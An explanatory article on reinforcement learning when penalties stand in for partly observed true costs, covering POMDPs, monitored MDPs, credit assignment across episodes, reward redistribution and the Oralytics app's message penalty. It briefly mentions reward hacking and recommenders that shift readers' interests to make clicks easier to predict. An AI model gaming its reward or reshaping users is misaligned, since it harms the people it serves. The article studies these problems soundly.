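# Reinforcement learning with penalties on partly observed proxy costs

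## What the question asks and the concepts it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act, guided by a number, called the reward, that it receives after each action. Designers choose how to compute the reward. Often they cannot write down the loss they want to avoid, so they subtract a penalty based on something they can measure, and hope that keeping the measured quantity low will also keep the real loss low. The question is whether such training still produces the best possible behaviour when the program or the people training it observe only part of what the penalty depends on.

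For example, *Delay-Optimal Transmission Scheduling Policies for Time-Correlated Fading Channels* (Dutta, Saha and colleagues, 2025) studies a base station that sends data packets to one user over a millimetre-wave link. Such high-frequency links carry a lot of data, but a passing person, a building or a tree can block them. Packets arrive at random and wait in a queue, and in each time slot the transmitter decides how many to try to send. Sending uses energy, which is wasted if the channel is blocked, but waiting delays the packets.

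A delay of a tenth of a second may be serious for a car warning the car behind it and irrelevant to a file downloading overnight, but no instrument at the base station measures how much a delay harms the user. Designers therefore penalize the delay itself. Dutta and colleagues instead penalize the length of the queue, which is one step further removed from that harm. They rely on Little's law, a result from queueing theory that the average number of packets waiting is proportional to the average time a packet waits.

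*Power Allocation for Delay Optimization in Device-to-Device Networks* (2025) sets the reward in each slot to minus the total number of packets in all the buffers. A packet that waits three slots adds three units of penalty, so the penalties over a whole run add up to approximately the total waiting time. Packets still in the buffer when the run ends make the computed average delay too high. The sum also leaves out transmission time, which is under a millisecond per packet, compared with an average delay of about five milliseconds at best.

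The true cost is the loss the designer wants to avoid, whether or not anything measures it. The proxy cost is the measurable quantity that stands in for it, here queue length or delay. The penalty is what training subtracts from the reward, usually a weight times the proxy cost. The transmitter's total cost per slot is the queue length plus a constant times the energy cost, and the constant sets how many waiting packets the designers will tolerate to save a unit of energy. Engineers often speak of minimising penalties instead of maximising rewards, as *Minimum-Latency Scheduling For Partial-Information Multiple Access Schemes* (2023) does with latency, but both descriptions specify the same behaviour.

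### States, returns and the Bellman equation

A state describes the situation completely enough that also knowing the past would not improve any prediction of what comes next. The transmitter's state consists of the queue length and whether the channel is clear or blocked. An action is the number of packets the transmitter tries to send in the slot. A policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed.

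Some problems divide into episodes, which are separate runs that end and start afresh. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) describes one such problem, in which a controller has a fixed number of video packets in its buffer and a fixed number of slots in which to send them. When the slots run out, the controller incurs a penalty for the packets left over. Dutta and colleagues' transmitter instead runs indefinitely.

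In either case what matters is the total over time. The return from time $t$ is the sum of rewards from then on, with later ones scaled down:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a feel for the sizes: at $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward of 1 that arrives fifteen steps from now counts for 0.86, and at $\gamma = 0.95$, with steps of a tenth of a second, the learner in effect plans about two seconds ahead. (Dutta and colleagues care about the average charge per slot over the long run. They solve the discounted problem on the way there and then let the discount factor approach 1.)

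At $\gamma = 0$ the learner is myopic, meaning that it maximises only the immediate reward. For the transmitter, the queue charge in a given slot depends on the packets already waiting when the slot begins, so sending cannot reduce that charge, only the next slot's. A myopic learner would therefore never send anything, because a transmission has an immediate cost and no immediate benefit.

Avoiding this takes some account of future value, the expected return from the next state onward. The Bellman equation ties the value of the present state to the values of the states that may follow it:

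$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

On the left, $V^*(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the best possible policy. On the right, $\max_a$ is the largest value the bracket takes over the available actions $a$. $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state will be $s'$. The sum is therefore the expected value of the next state, which the discount factor $\gamma$ scales down by one step. An action that maximises the bracket in every state is an optimal policy.

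$V^*$ appears on both sides of the equation, but when $\gamma$ is below 1 there is exactly one solution. One can reach it by starting from any guess, computing the right-hand side, and repeatedly feeding the result back in. This works because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, as *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (Liotet, 2023) explains. The procedure requires $P$ and $R$, but a reinforcement-learning system usually has neither and has to estimate what it needs from the rewards it records. Errors and gaps in those records carry over into the estimates.

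### Beliefs about hidden states

The Bellman equation as written assumes that the state is known. The transmitter can observe its queue, but it can observe the channel only by sending. An acknowledgement from the receiver means the channel was clear in that slot, and a missing one means it was blocked. Testing the channel continuously would use too much capacity.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the standard treatment of such problems. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, like any other decision process. It also has a set of possible observations and the probability of each one given the action taken and the resulting state. The policy receives the observation instead of the state, but as Liotet notes, the rewards still depend on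 the actual state, whether or not it is known.

Acting on the latest observation alone works poorly here. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building, which would have to do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. It needs a memory of what it has done and seen. The usual way to compress that memory is a belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given the whole history of actions and observations. If the probabilities come from a correct model of the process, the belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to choosing an action.

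For the transmitter the belief is a single number $b$, the probability that the channel is clear. In their simulations Dutta and colleagues mostly use a channel that, if blocked, clears by the next slot with probability 0.2 and, if clear, stays clear with probability 0.9. After a failed attempt, therefore, $b$ is 0.2 in the next slot. After a success it is 0.9. After a silent slot the transmitter has to combine the two possibilities:

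$$b' = 0.9\,b + 0.2\,(1-b)$$

If the agent stays silent after a failure, its belief that the channel is clear rises from 0.2 to 0.34, then 0.44, then 0.51, and approaches two thirds, the long-run share of time the channel is clear. The agent needs these probabilities rather than just the most likely state, because 0.2 and 0.44 both round to "blocked" even though a packet is more than twice as likely to get through at 0.44.

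The Bellman equation applies again once the state is the pair of queue length and belief. If the transmitter sends, then with probability $b$ the packets leave the queue and the belief rises to 0.9, and with probability $1-b$ the packets stay and the belief drops to 0.2. A transmission therefore both moves packets and tests the channel, and the equation accounts for both without a separate bonus for information. But computing an exact solution is, in Murphy's words, "wildly intractable" in general, so practical systems use a window of recent observations or a neural network with memory.

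### Two ways observation can fail

During training, information about costs is used both to choose actions and to compute the training signal that grades them. The information available for these two uses can be quite different, and either can be incomplete while the other is complete. For example, a transmitter that trains in a simulator may be graded on quantities that it will never be able to observe.

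In one kind of failure, training applies the full penalty, but the policy cannot observe the state that the penalty depends on. The transmitter studied by Dutta and colleagues is a slightly indirect example. It observes the length of its own queue and is penalized for every waiting packet, but it cannot observe whether the channel is clear. The channel's state determines whether a transmission will shorten the queue and so reduce the penalties in later slots.

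The other kind leaves part of the cost out of the training signal. Suppose the designers of a different transmitter penalize delay using a time stamp that the receiver returns for each delivered packet, and the transmitter may discard packets. A packet that waits forty slots and then arrives adds forty to the penalty. One that waits forty slots and is then discarded returns no time stamp and adds nothing, although the user loses something in both cases. This can happen even if the transmitter observes its queue and channel perfectly, so that no state is hidden from it.

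Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, make the same distinction between POMDPs, where the state is only partly observable, and monitored Markov decision processes, where the reward is. A separate process, the monitor, determines when the learner observes the reward. Their example is a robot that waters house plants and learns from its owner's approval. When the owner is out, the robot receives no approval, but the plants still need water and the objective still counts the rewards the robot doesn't see.

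*Beyond Optimism* (2024) illustrates what follows from that. A learner moves through a small grid toward a rewarding cell, and can press a button that makes rewards visible but incurs a penalty. The best policy is to walk straight to the cell without pressing the button, since the learner receives the reward whether or not it observes it. But the learner has to press the button at some point to find out that this is the best policy.

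How much of the cost data is missing depends on the observation probability, which is the chance that a cost is recorded given the state and action. For the transmitter that discards packets, this probability is 1 after a delivery and 0 after a discard, so the transmitter's choices affect which costs are recorded. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats a probability of exactly zero as a separate case. With enough training, a cost that is recorded one time in a hundred will appear in the data, but a cost with no chance of being recorded never will.

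The two failures need different remedies, which is the main reason to distinguish them. A better memory improves the transmitter's estimate of the channel, but it doesn't add discarded packets to the proxy cost.

### Three meanings of "optimal"

A policy can be "still optimal" in three senses, which differ in the objective and in the policies it is compared with. It may be best for the penalised reward, which is the reward used in training, among the policies that training could produce on the same observations. It may be best for the true objective, which counts the true cost in place of the penalty, among all policies, including ones that see every hidden state. Or it may be best for the true objective among policies that use only the available observations.

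An invented example shows how the penalised cost and the true cost can differ. One silent slot after a failure, the transmitter's belief that the channel is clear is 0.34. It has one packet and one chance to send it, at an energy cost of 1. If the packet does not get through, the user loses 5, but the designers underestimated this loss and set the penalty at 2. Sending has an expected penalised cost of 1 + 0.66 × 2 = 2.32 and an expected true cost of 1 + 0.66 × 5 = 4.30.

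| Rule | Expected penalised cost | Expected true cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the packet | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Send the packet | 2.32 | 4.30 |
| Send only if the channel is clear | 1.66 | 3.64 |

Each meaning of "optimal" selects a different rule. Sending only when the channel is clear is the best policy overall, but it requires a view of the channel that the transmitter does not have. Of the other two rules, training on the penalised reward favours holding the packet, at 2.00 against 2.32 for sending. Judged by the true cost, sending is the best rule possible with the information available.

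If the designers raise the penalty to 5, so that it equals the user's loss, training then favours sending. This is the best policy available to a transmitter that cannot see the channel, but its average cost is 0.66 higher than that of the rule for a transmitter that can. People who agree about every number in the table may therefore disagree about whether the policy is optimal, depending on which transmitter they have in mind.

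Optimality for the penalised reward is, on its own, weak evidence that a policy is good. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a badly designed reward can produce behaviour that is "mathematically optimal but practically wrong", a problem called reward hacking. The two senses that refer to the true objective are harder to apply when a cost can never be recorded, because the data may fit several possible true objectives with different optimal policies, and further training will not tell them apart. In that case, *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* uses minimax-optimality, which roughly means choosing the policy that does best under the worst assumption about the unobservable rewards. Whether a policy trained on a delay penalty stays optimal therefore depends on which meaning of "optimal" is used and, for the true objective, on whether the data could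 identify that objective.

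## Rewards that depend on decisions from earlier episodes

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for an outcome. Marvin Minsky described it in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines it as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. It is hard because feedback tends to come late and carry little information about its causes, so it can be difficult to tell whether a good result came from the actions or from luck.

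Most learners assign credit through the return, making an action more likely if the rewards that follow it add up to more than usual. Discounting gives distant rewards little weight in that sum, and unrelated rewards in between add noise. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) show the effect of this noise in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*. Their agent had to find a coloured square, spend thirty seconds collecting apples, and then pick the matching square from a line-up. It learned the task when the apples were worth nothing, but failed when the apple rewards varied enough from episode to episode, even though their average stayed the same.

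### Why credit stops at the end of an episode

Discounting and noise weaken the credit an action gets for a distant reward, but an action gets no credit at all for rewards that arrive after its episode ends. Hung and colleagues describe the usual assumption that each episode is independent of the others except for what the agent has learned, so the return only counts rewards up to the episode's last step.

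An action in one episode can lower a reward in the next, an effect called the action's carryover. The lower reward reduces the returns of actions taken in the next episode. The action that caused it is not penalized, however large the loss and however close $\gamma$ is to 1. More data will not help, because that action's return includes only rewards from its own episode.

Designers might train the packet transmitter in episodes of 100 slots and let the queue carry over between episodes. Each attempt to send a packet costs 5 units of energy, each waiting packet costs 1 unit per slot, and an attempt succeeds at most 90% of the time. With $n$ slots remaining after the present one, sending a packet saves at most $0.9n$ units on average before the episode ends, so it is worthwhile only if $n$ is at least 6. Unless the designers added a penalty for leftover packets to represent their later cost,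 the transmitter would learn to send nothing in the last six slots of every episode and leave the waiting packets for the next episode.

### Late news about an old episode

A cost can also belong entirely to one episode but become known late. Suppose a shop recommends a product on Monday and the customer buys it on Thursday. Once the shop matches the sale to the recommendation, Monday's total is complete and the learner can use it as usual. But if Monday's recommendation annoys customers and fewer of them come back on Thursday, the loss appears in Thursday's total, and waiting longer will not add it to Monday's.

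Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2022), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, study late news. Their learner plays $K$ episodes, each from the same starting state, and hears about episode $k$ only at the end of episode $k + d_k$. Costs may change arbitrarily between episodes, and the delays $d_k$ may differ and have no fixed limit. Lancewicki and colleagues judge the learner by its regret, which is its total expected cost minus that of the best single policy, chosen with hindsight over all $K$ episodes:

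$$R_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} V_k(\pi_k) - \min_{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{K} V_k(\pi)$$

Here $V_k(\pi)$ is the expected cost of policy $\pi$ in episode $k$, and $\pi_k$ is the policy the learner used in that episode. If regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average excess cost per episode shrinks towards zero.

When the feedback includes the cost of every action in every state, their algorithm keeps regret to the order of $\sqrt{K+D}$, where $D$ is the sum of all the delays. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better. Ignoring factors for the size of the problem, 10,000 episodes without delay give a regret of about 100. If feedback on every episode arrives ten episodes late, $D$ is 100,000 and regret rises to about 332, or 0.033 per episode instead of 0.01. When the learner observes only the costs it incurred, the general bound is weaker, of order $(K+D)^{2/3}$.

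The algorithm updates its policy with whatever feedback has arrived, evaluating each old episode under the policy it used at the time. A simpler scheme rotates through several copies of an ordinary algorithm, one more than the longest delay, so that each copy has its feedback before its next turn. Its regret depends on the worst delay, so the loss of a single episode's feedback could ruin the guarantee. (Late observation of the state, which Agarwal and Aggarwal (2020) treat in *Blind Decision Making*, is a separate difficulty, because it affects what the policy knows when it acts.)

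### The two-action example

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) devised a very small problem as the second of two "unit tests" for learning algorithms. In each round the learner either cooperates or defects. Its reward depends on that choice and on its choice in the previous round, so it is in effect playing a prisoner's dilemma against its past self.

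| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

The hidden state is the previous action. The learner observes nothing, so its policy is a single probability of defecting. In either row, the reward for defecting is 1/2 higher than for cooperating, but defecting also puts the learner in the upper row for the next round, where both rewards are lower by 1.

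A learner that always cooperates stays in the bottom right cell and earns 0 per round. One that always defects stays in the top left and earns −1/2. Alternating gives 1/2 and −1 in turn, an average of −1/4. With a discount factor $\gamma$, cooperating instead of defecting changes the return by

$$-\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma \cdot 1$$

which is positive when $\gamma$ exceeds 1/2. The two effects simply add, so this holds whatever the learner does in other rounds. If each round is its own episode, however, the return contains only the immediate reward and defecting is always better.

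The example also shows why a regret bound for delayed feedback does not account for carryover. If each round is an episode and its rewards are taken as given, defecting beats cooperating by 1/2 in every round. The best fixed policy in hindsight is therefore to defect, and a learner that always defects has zero regret, even though it earns 1/2 less per round than one that always cooperates. This form of regret compares policies on the rewards that occurred and ignores that a different policy would have led to different rewards.

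Krueger and colleagues want the learner to defect. They have in mind systems such as news recommenders, which can become more accurate either by predicting clicks better or by changing their readers so that clicks are easier to predict. A designer who objects to changing the readers may prefer a myopic learner, and the example tests whether a learner meant to be myopic actually is. But if the true cost includes the next round's loss, the right policy is to cooperate, and a learner that passes their test has the wrong policy.

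### What myopic learners do in practice

The baseline in the experiment is REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely in proportion to the rewards that follow them. With a discount factor of 0, it learned to defect almost every time.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and at regular intervals replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still had a discount factor of 0, but many populations now cooperated, especially large ones with short intervals. The selection step compares learners on their reward in the last round of the interval, and a learner that has been cooperating tends to score better. This outer procedure therefore favours cooperation, even though each learner's own algorithm cannot credit an action for rewards in later rounds. Cooperation also appeared when they used REINFORCE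 as the outer procedure to maximise the summed reward over each interval, but only if the interval was longer than one round.

Population-based training produced cooperation even with intervals of a single round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and therefore earns more. They tested this with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. They set its discount factor to 0, used no population, and had it choose at random 10% of the time. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

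If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the learner would estimate 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so it would defect. But it tends to repeat whichever action it currently favours. Its occasional defections while it favours cooperation earn 0.45 on average, because they nearly always follow a cooperative round, but defections earn −0.45 on average while it favours defection. The estimate for defecting mixes rewards from both periods. Whenever this estimate rises above the one for cooperating, the learner switches to defection and receives a run of −1/2 rewards, which lowers the estimate again.

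The effect is fragile. Only 10 of the 30 runs in the larger set ended in cooperation, and the learner began all 30 with one artificial memory of a bad defection and in a cooperative state. Without that set-up, it always learned to defect. Where the effect did appear, it persisted in runs of 50,000 rounds. A discount factor of 0 therefore does not guarantee that a learner will ignore carryover, but a designer who wants carryover counted can hardly rely on this effect.

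### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping for designers who want the learner to ignore carryover. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and each moves to another copy after every step. A learner that cooperates then raises the next reward of the learner that takes its place, so selection no longer favours cooperation.

In the two-action example, this brought cooperation down to nearly the baseline level, except in a population of ten learners with selection after every round, where up to 20% of actions were still cooperative. None of the Q-learning runs ended up mostly cooperating.

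Context swapping did not work in their simulation of a news recommender, where showing readers an article increases their interest in its topic, and readers who dislike what they see use the service less. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but also changed readers' interests faster and further. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce this change. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuited to this case because each copy eventually has a different readership, so a recommender that moves between copies faces a different task each time. Without population-based training, swapping mainly hindered learning.

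### Carrying the state and the return across the boundary

If the later losses do count, the designer has to connect an action to its effect in the next episode. The designer can start by adding the carried-over state to the observation. This state is the previous action in the two-action example, and the queue at the start of the episode for the transmitter. The designer has to know what carries over and record it, which is easy for a queue and hard for something like a reader's loss of trust.

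This alone changes little, because a myopic learner that sees its previous action will still defect in both rows. The learner must also value the state in which an episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a learner that will cooperate from the next round on, starting a round after cooperation is worth 0 and starting one after defection is worth −1. Defecting after a cooperative round then yields 1/2 − 0.9 = −0.4, which is worse than the 0 from cooperating.

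A better memory is no substitute for this. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between how far back a policy must remember and its credit assignment length, which is the number of steps before the best action's total reward overtakes that of every other action. Always cooperating requires no memory, but its credit assignment length is two rounds, because cooperating is behind by 1/2 after the first round and pulls ahead only in the second. In the paper's experiments, Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, let learners use observations from 1,500 steps earlier but did not improve long-term credit assignment.

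Designers can also treat all the episodes as one continuing process. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes learning over a single uninterrupted lifetime as in some sense the default setting of reinforcement learning, though most researchers find it harder than learning in episodes.

A compromise keeps the episodes but lets the return run past them. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, give a language model several consecutive attempts at a task and define the return for step $t$ of attempt $n$ as

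$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts, $g_t^{(n)}$ is the ordinary return from step $t$ to the end of attempt $n$, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole return of a later attempt $m$, and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is a second discount factor that applies once per attempt. If each round of the two-action example is an attempt, the default $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ of 0.6 makes cooperating better by 0.1, except in the last round of the chain.

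Every attempt starts from the same position, and the model carries over only its memory of earlier attempts, including notes it writes about what went wrong. On Minesweeper, the model solved 44.1% of boards on the first attempt, compared with 52.0% for the best ordinary method. Within three attempts, it solved 74.4%, compared with 55.1%. The pattern was the same on a simulated shopping task. This would be expected if early attempts earn credit for later successes, because the model would then give up some immediate success to gain information.

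The method needs a record of the later rewards in the same chain and a memory that passes between episodes. It also must run the episodes one after another instead of in parallel, which roughly doubled the training time. *MAGE* (2026) uses the same two-part return but rewards each episode for its improvement over the previous one. The length of the chain is also limited in practice. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) kept its experiments to fairly short interactions because the base model could read only 32,000 tokens (word fragments) at once.

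### Moving a late reward to its cause

Another approach keeps the learner the same and changes when it receives the reward. In the two-action example, cooperating adds 1 to the next round's reward. A designer could give that 1 immediately instead. Cooperating would then give a reward of 0 and defecting −1/2, regardless of the previous action, so even a myopic learner would cooperate.

That requires the designer to know which action caused what. Return decomposition tries to learn these links from data. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) train a neural network to predict an episode's total reward from its sequence of states and actions. The network updates its prediction at every step, and the change becomes that step's reward. If the predicted total falls from 10 to 4 when a robot takes a wrong turn, the turn gets a reward of −6 at once, although the loss itself may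 come much later. This can save much training, because they prove that with temporal-difference learning, which passes value back from one state to the one before, the number of updates needed to correct the estimates grows exponentially with the delay.

They also prove that redistribution leaves the optimal policies unchanged as long as the rewards in every episode still add up to the original total. Their algorithms assume no discounting. With a discount factor of 0.3, defecting is the best policy in the two-action example, but the redistributed rewards would still favour cooperating.

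Return decomposition needs completed episodes, with their full sequences of states and actions and their total rewards. To capture carryover, a sequence has to span the boundary between episodes, because a network that receives the two episodes separately cannot link an action in one to a loss in the other. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that cuts an episode in two and learns how much each part contributed. This version also assumes that the total reward is a sum of rewards for individual steps, which would not hold for a cost such as the longest packet delay.

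Hindsight credit assignment instead works backwards from what happened. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, compare two probabilities: $\pi(a \mid x)$, the chance that the policy takes action $a$ in state $x$, and $h_k(a \mid x, X_k)$, the chance that it took $a$ given that state $X_k$ followed $k$ steps later. They prove that the value of an action is

$$Q^\pi(x,a) = r(x,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k\, \frac{h_k(a \mid x, X_k)}{\pi(a \mid x)}\, R_k\Big]$$

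where $r(x,a)$ is the expected immediate reward, $R_k$ is the reward $k$ steps later, and the expectation is over runs of the policy. If the later state is equally likely whichever action came first, the ratio is 1 and the reward $R_k$ does not distinguish between the actions. If the action made the later state more likely, the ratio is above 1.

If a learner in the two-action example cooperates half the time and can see in the next round that it cooperated before, the ratio is 2 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. With the four rewards, the next round then contributes 1/4 to the value of cooperating and −3/4 to that of defecting, before discounting. The difference is 1, which equals the carryover. But if the next observation is empty, as in the original problem, the ratio is 1 for both actions, so the next round contributes −1/4 to the value of each and the difference no longer includes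 the carryover.

So the method has to observe a later state that reveals the effect of the earlier action, and learn the probability $h_k$ from experience. Harutyunyan and colleagues also derive a version that uses the total return in place of the later state. That could help here because the next reward, which is 1/2 or 0 after cooperation and −1/2 or −1 after defection, reveals the earlier action. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) avoids training a separate model of $h_k$ by showing a language model the eventual outcome and using the model's own knowledge to judge which actions led to it.

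Such shortcuts are attractive because language-model agents now work through very long tasks, often with a single reward at the end. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), spreading that reward over more decisions changes more actions at once without showing which one mattered. In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) have a language model read the record of an episode, name the earlier events that best explain each outcome, and give each event a weight. A program then moves the reward to those events in proportion to their weights. It can repeat this step for the causes of those events, and the total reward always stays the same.

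They tested this in Crafter, a survival game in which a player gathers materials to make tools, and gave all the reward at the end of the episode. In one set of episodes, the final reward was 4. The method's first step moved this reward to collecting wood, making a sword and collecting stone, and the second passed part of it back to placing a table and making a pickaxe. With episodes of up to 150 steps, the method did about as well as LaRe, an earlier technique that also uses a language model. With up to 1,000 steps, it scored about twice as much as LaRe, while a standard algorithm without redistribution scored close to random play.

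The explanations can be wrong even when the total reward is unchanged. If the language model assigns a reward to an event before the decisive action, a learner that credits each action with the rewards from that step onward will give the decisive action no credit for it. The method also needs a record that contains both the cause and the effect. In another test, Corcoll and colleagues used a streaming service's logs, which contained both, and rewarded each recommendation according to how many later events the language model connected to it. The resulting system reproduced the service's past recommendations 3.75 times as often as the baseline did. This figure measures agreement with old logs and does not show whether users would have behaved differently had they received other recommendations.

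## How a penalty can replace a future cost

Moving a late reward to the action that caused it requires a record that links the two. A designer who already knows roughly how much harm an action will do can instead penalize the action for that harm immediately, without keeping a record. The rewards in later rounds stay the same, and the learner can remain myopic.

### The exact charge

In a state $s$ with two actions, 0 and 1, a far-sighted learner compares the immediate reward plus the discounted future value of each. Rearranging the Bellman equation shows that it should take action 1 when

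$$R(s,1) - R(s,0) > \eta(s)$$

$$\eta(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s') \mid s, 0\big] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s') \mid s, 1\big]$$

The left side of the inequality is what action 1 gains now, and $\eta(s)$ is the future value it forgoes. A myopic learner treats $\eta(s)$ as zero, so it takes action 1 whenever that action gains anything now. If the designer subtracts exactly $\eta(s)$ from the reward for action 1, the myopic learner applies the same test as a far-sighted one and makes the same choice. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses this derivation to justify a penalty in a health app. With more than two actions, the penalty for each action is the highest expected future value among all the actions minus that action's own expected future value.

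In the two-action example, defecting lowers the next reward by 1 whatever the learner does next, so the penalty for defecting is $\gamma \times 1$, or 0.9 at a discount factor of 0.9. The penalty is larger than the immediate gain of 0.5, so the myopic learner now cooperates. It doesn't need to observe its previous action, because the gain and the penalty are the same whatever that action was.

Any charge above 0.5 would have had the same result, so a designer who only checks whether the learner cooperates could not tell a charge of 0.9 from one of 0.6 or 5. With a charge of 0.4, defecting is still better by 0.1, so the penalty lowers the recorded reward without changing what the learner does.

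The size of the penalty matters once the immediate gain varies. Suppose defecting gains 0.5 in most rounds but 0.7 or 1.2 in some, and the learner sees the gain before it chooses. The harm to the next round is still 1, so the right penalty is still 0.9.

| Gain from defecting | Charge 0.4 | Charge 0.6 | Charge 0.9 | Charge 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | defects (wrong) | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
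| 0.7 | defects (wrong) | defects (wrong) | cooperates | cooperates |
| 1.2 | defects | defects | defects | cooperates (wrong) |

With each wrong choice, the learner loses the difference between the gain from defecting and 0.9. With a penalty of 1.5, it gives up 0.3 every time it cooperates in a round where defecting gains 1.2. Setting the penalty high to be safe therefore makes the learner lose reward when the action is most worth taking.

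The charge is also only right for a myopic learner. A learner that already has a discount factor of 0.9 would count the harm twice, as 1.8, and would cooperate even when defecting gains 1.2. (Potential-based shaping, an added reward that leaves the best policy unchanged, is meant for learners of that kind.)

### Oralytics

Oralytics is a phone app for people at risk of dental disease. Participants get an electric toothbrush that records how they brush. Twice a day, about an hour before they usually brush, an algorithm decides whether to send them an encouraging message. Each person takes part for 70 days, so the algorithm makes 140 decisions per person.

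The designers assumed that a message can only help or have no effect on the next brushing. A myopic learner would therefore gain little by withholding one. But people who get too many messages may tire of them and stop responding. This loss of response is the true cost, and neither the toothbrush nor the app can measure it.

A far-sighted learner could in principle work out this cost from experience. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain why they did not use one. Brushing varies a lot from day to day, and 140 decisions per person is too little data to estimate how messages change a person's later state. Errors in that estimate could have kept the algorithm from learning much during the study. They chose a contextual bandit, a learner that takes the present state into account but treats each decision as if it had no effect on later ones.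 They then added the later effect by hand, through the reward:

$$R_t = Q_t - C_t$$

$Q_t$ is brushing quality, which is the number of seconds the person brushed minus the seconds of excessive pressure, up to a maximum of 180. $C_t$ is zero if the algorithm sends no message. If it sends one,

$$C_t = \xi_1\,\mathbb{1}[\bar B_t > 111]\;\mathbb{1}[\bar A_t > 0.5] \;+\; \xi_2\,\mathbb{1}[\bar A_t > 0.8]$$

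Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. $\bar B_t$ is the person's average brushing quality over the past week, and $\bar A_t$ is the share of the past week's 14 decisions at which the algorithm sent a message. Both averages give more weight to recent decisions, with the latest counting for 0.11 of the total and the one from a week ago for 0.04.

The threshold of 111 seconds is the median brushing time in an earlier study. The scientific team set the limits of 0.5 and 0.8 by judging how many messages are too many. Good brushers have the lower limit because the team expected messages to annoy them sooner. The weights $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ set the size of the penalty in seconds of brushing.

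If both weights are 100, these are the charges for sending one more message:

| Recent brushing quality | Messages at 60% of recent decisions | Messages at 85% of recent decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 0 | 100 |
| 120 seconds | 100 | 200 |

Brushing quality cannot exceed 180, so a penalty of 200 in that state is more than any message could gain and effectively bans sending one.

The algorithm also observes $\bar A_t$ as a feature, so it can learn to send fewer messages to people who have already received many, if messages help them less. Observing $\bar A_t$ alone would not solve the problem, because the algorithm would cut back once people had tired but would not count the future cost of the messages that tired them. Similarly, a myopic learner in the two-action example still defects when it can observe its previous action.

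### Setting the weights with simulated users

The designers had no data on how people tire of messages, because the earlier study on which they based their simulation, ROBAS 3, had recorded brushing without sending any. They fitted a model to each participant's data for whether the person brushed and for how long. They then drew an invented message effect for each simulated user, of a size that seemed plausible next to the other influences on brushing.

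The simulation represented tiredness by multiplying the effect of messages on a user by a factor $E$ whenever the user had received too many. The experiments used values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0 for $E$, where 0 means that messages stop working altogether. If the user was still receiving too many messages a week later, the effect shrank by the same factor again. Otherwise, it recovered fully.

For each value of $E$ and each pair of weights, Trella and colleagues simulated 100 trials with 72 users. They judged the results by brushing quality, without the penalty, for the average user and the user at the 25th percentile. Setting both weights to zero gave the worst result in every comparison. The best weights were higher when tiredness was more severe. When it was mild, the average user did best with $\xi_1$ at zero, since the extra messages did more good than harm. Users near the 25th percentile also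 did best with $\xi_1$ at zero, because they rarely brushed well enough for that part of the penalty to apply. The team planned to use 100 for both weights as a compromise.

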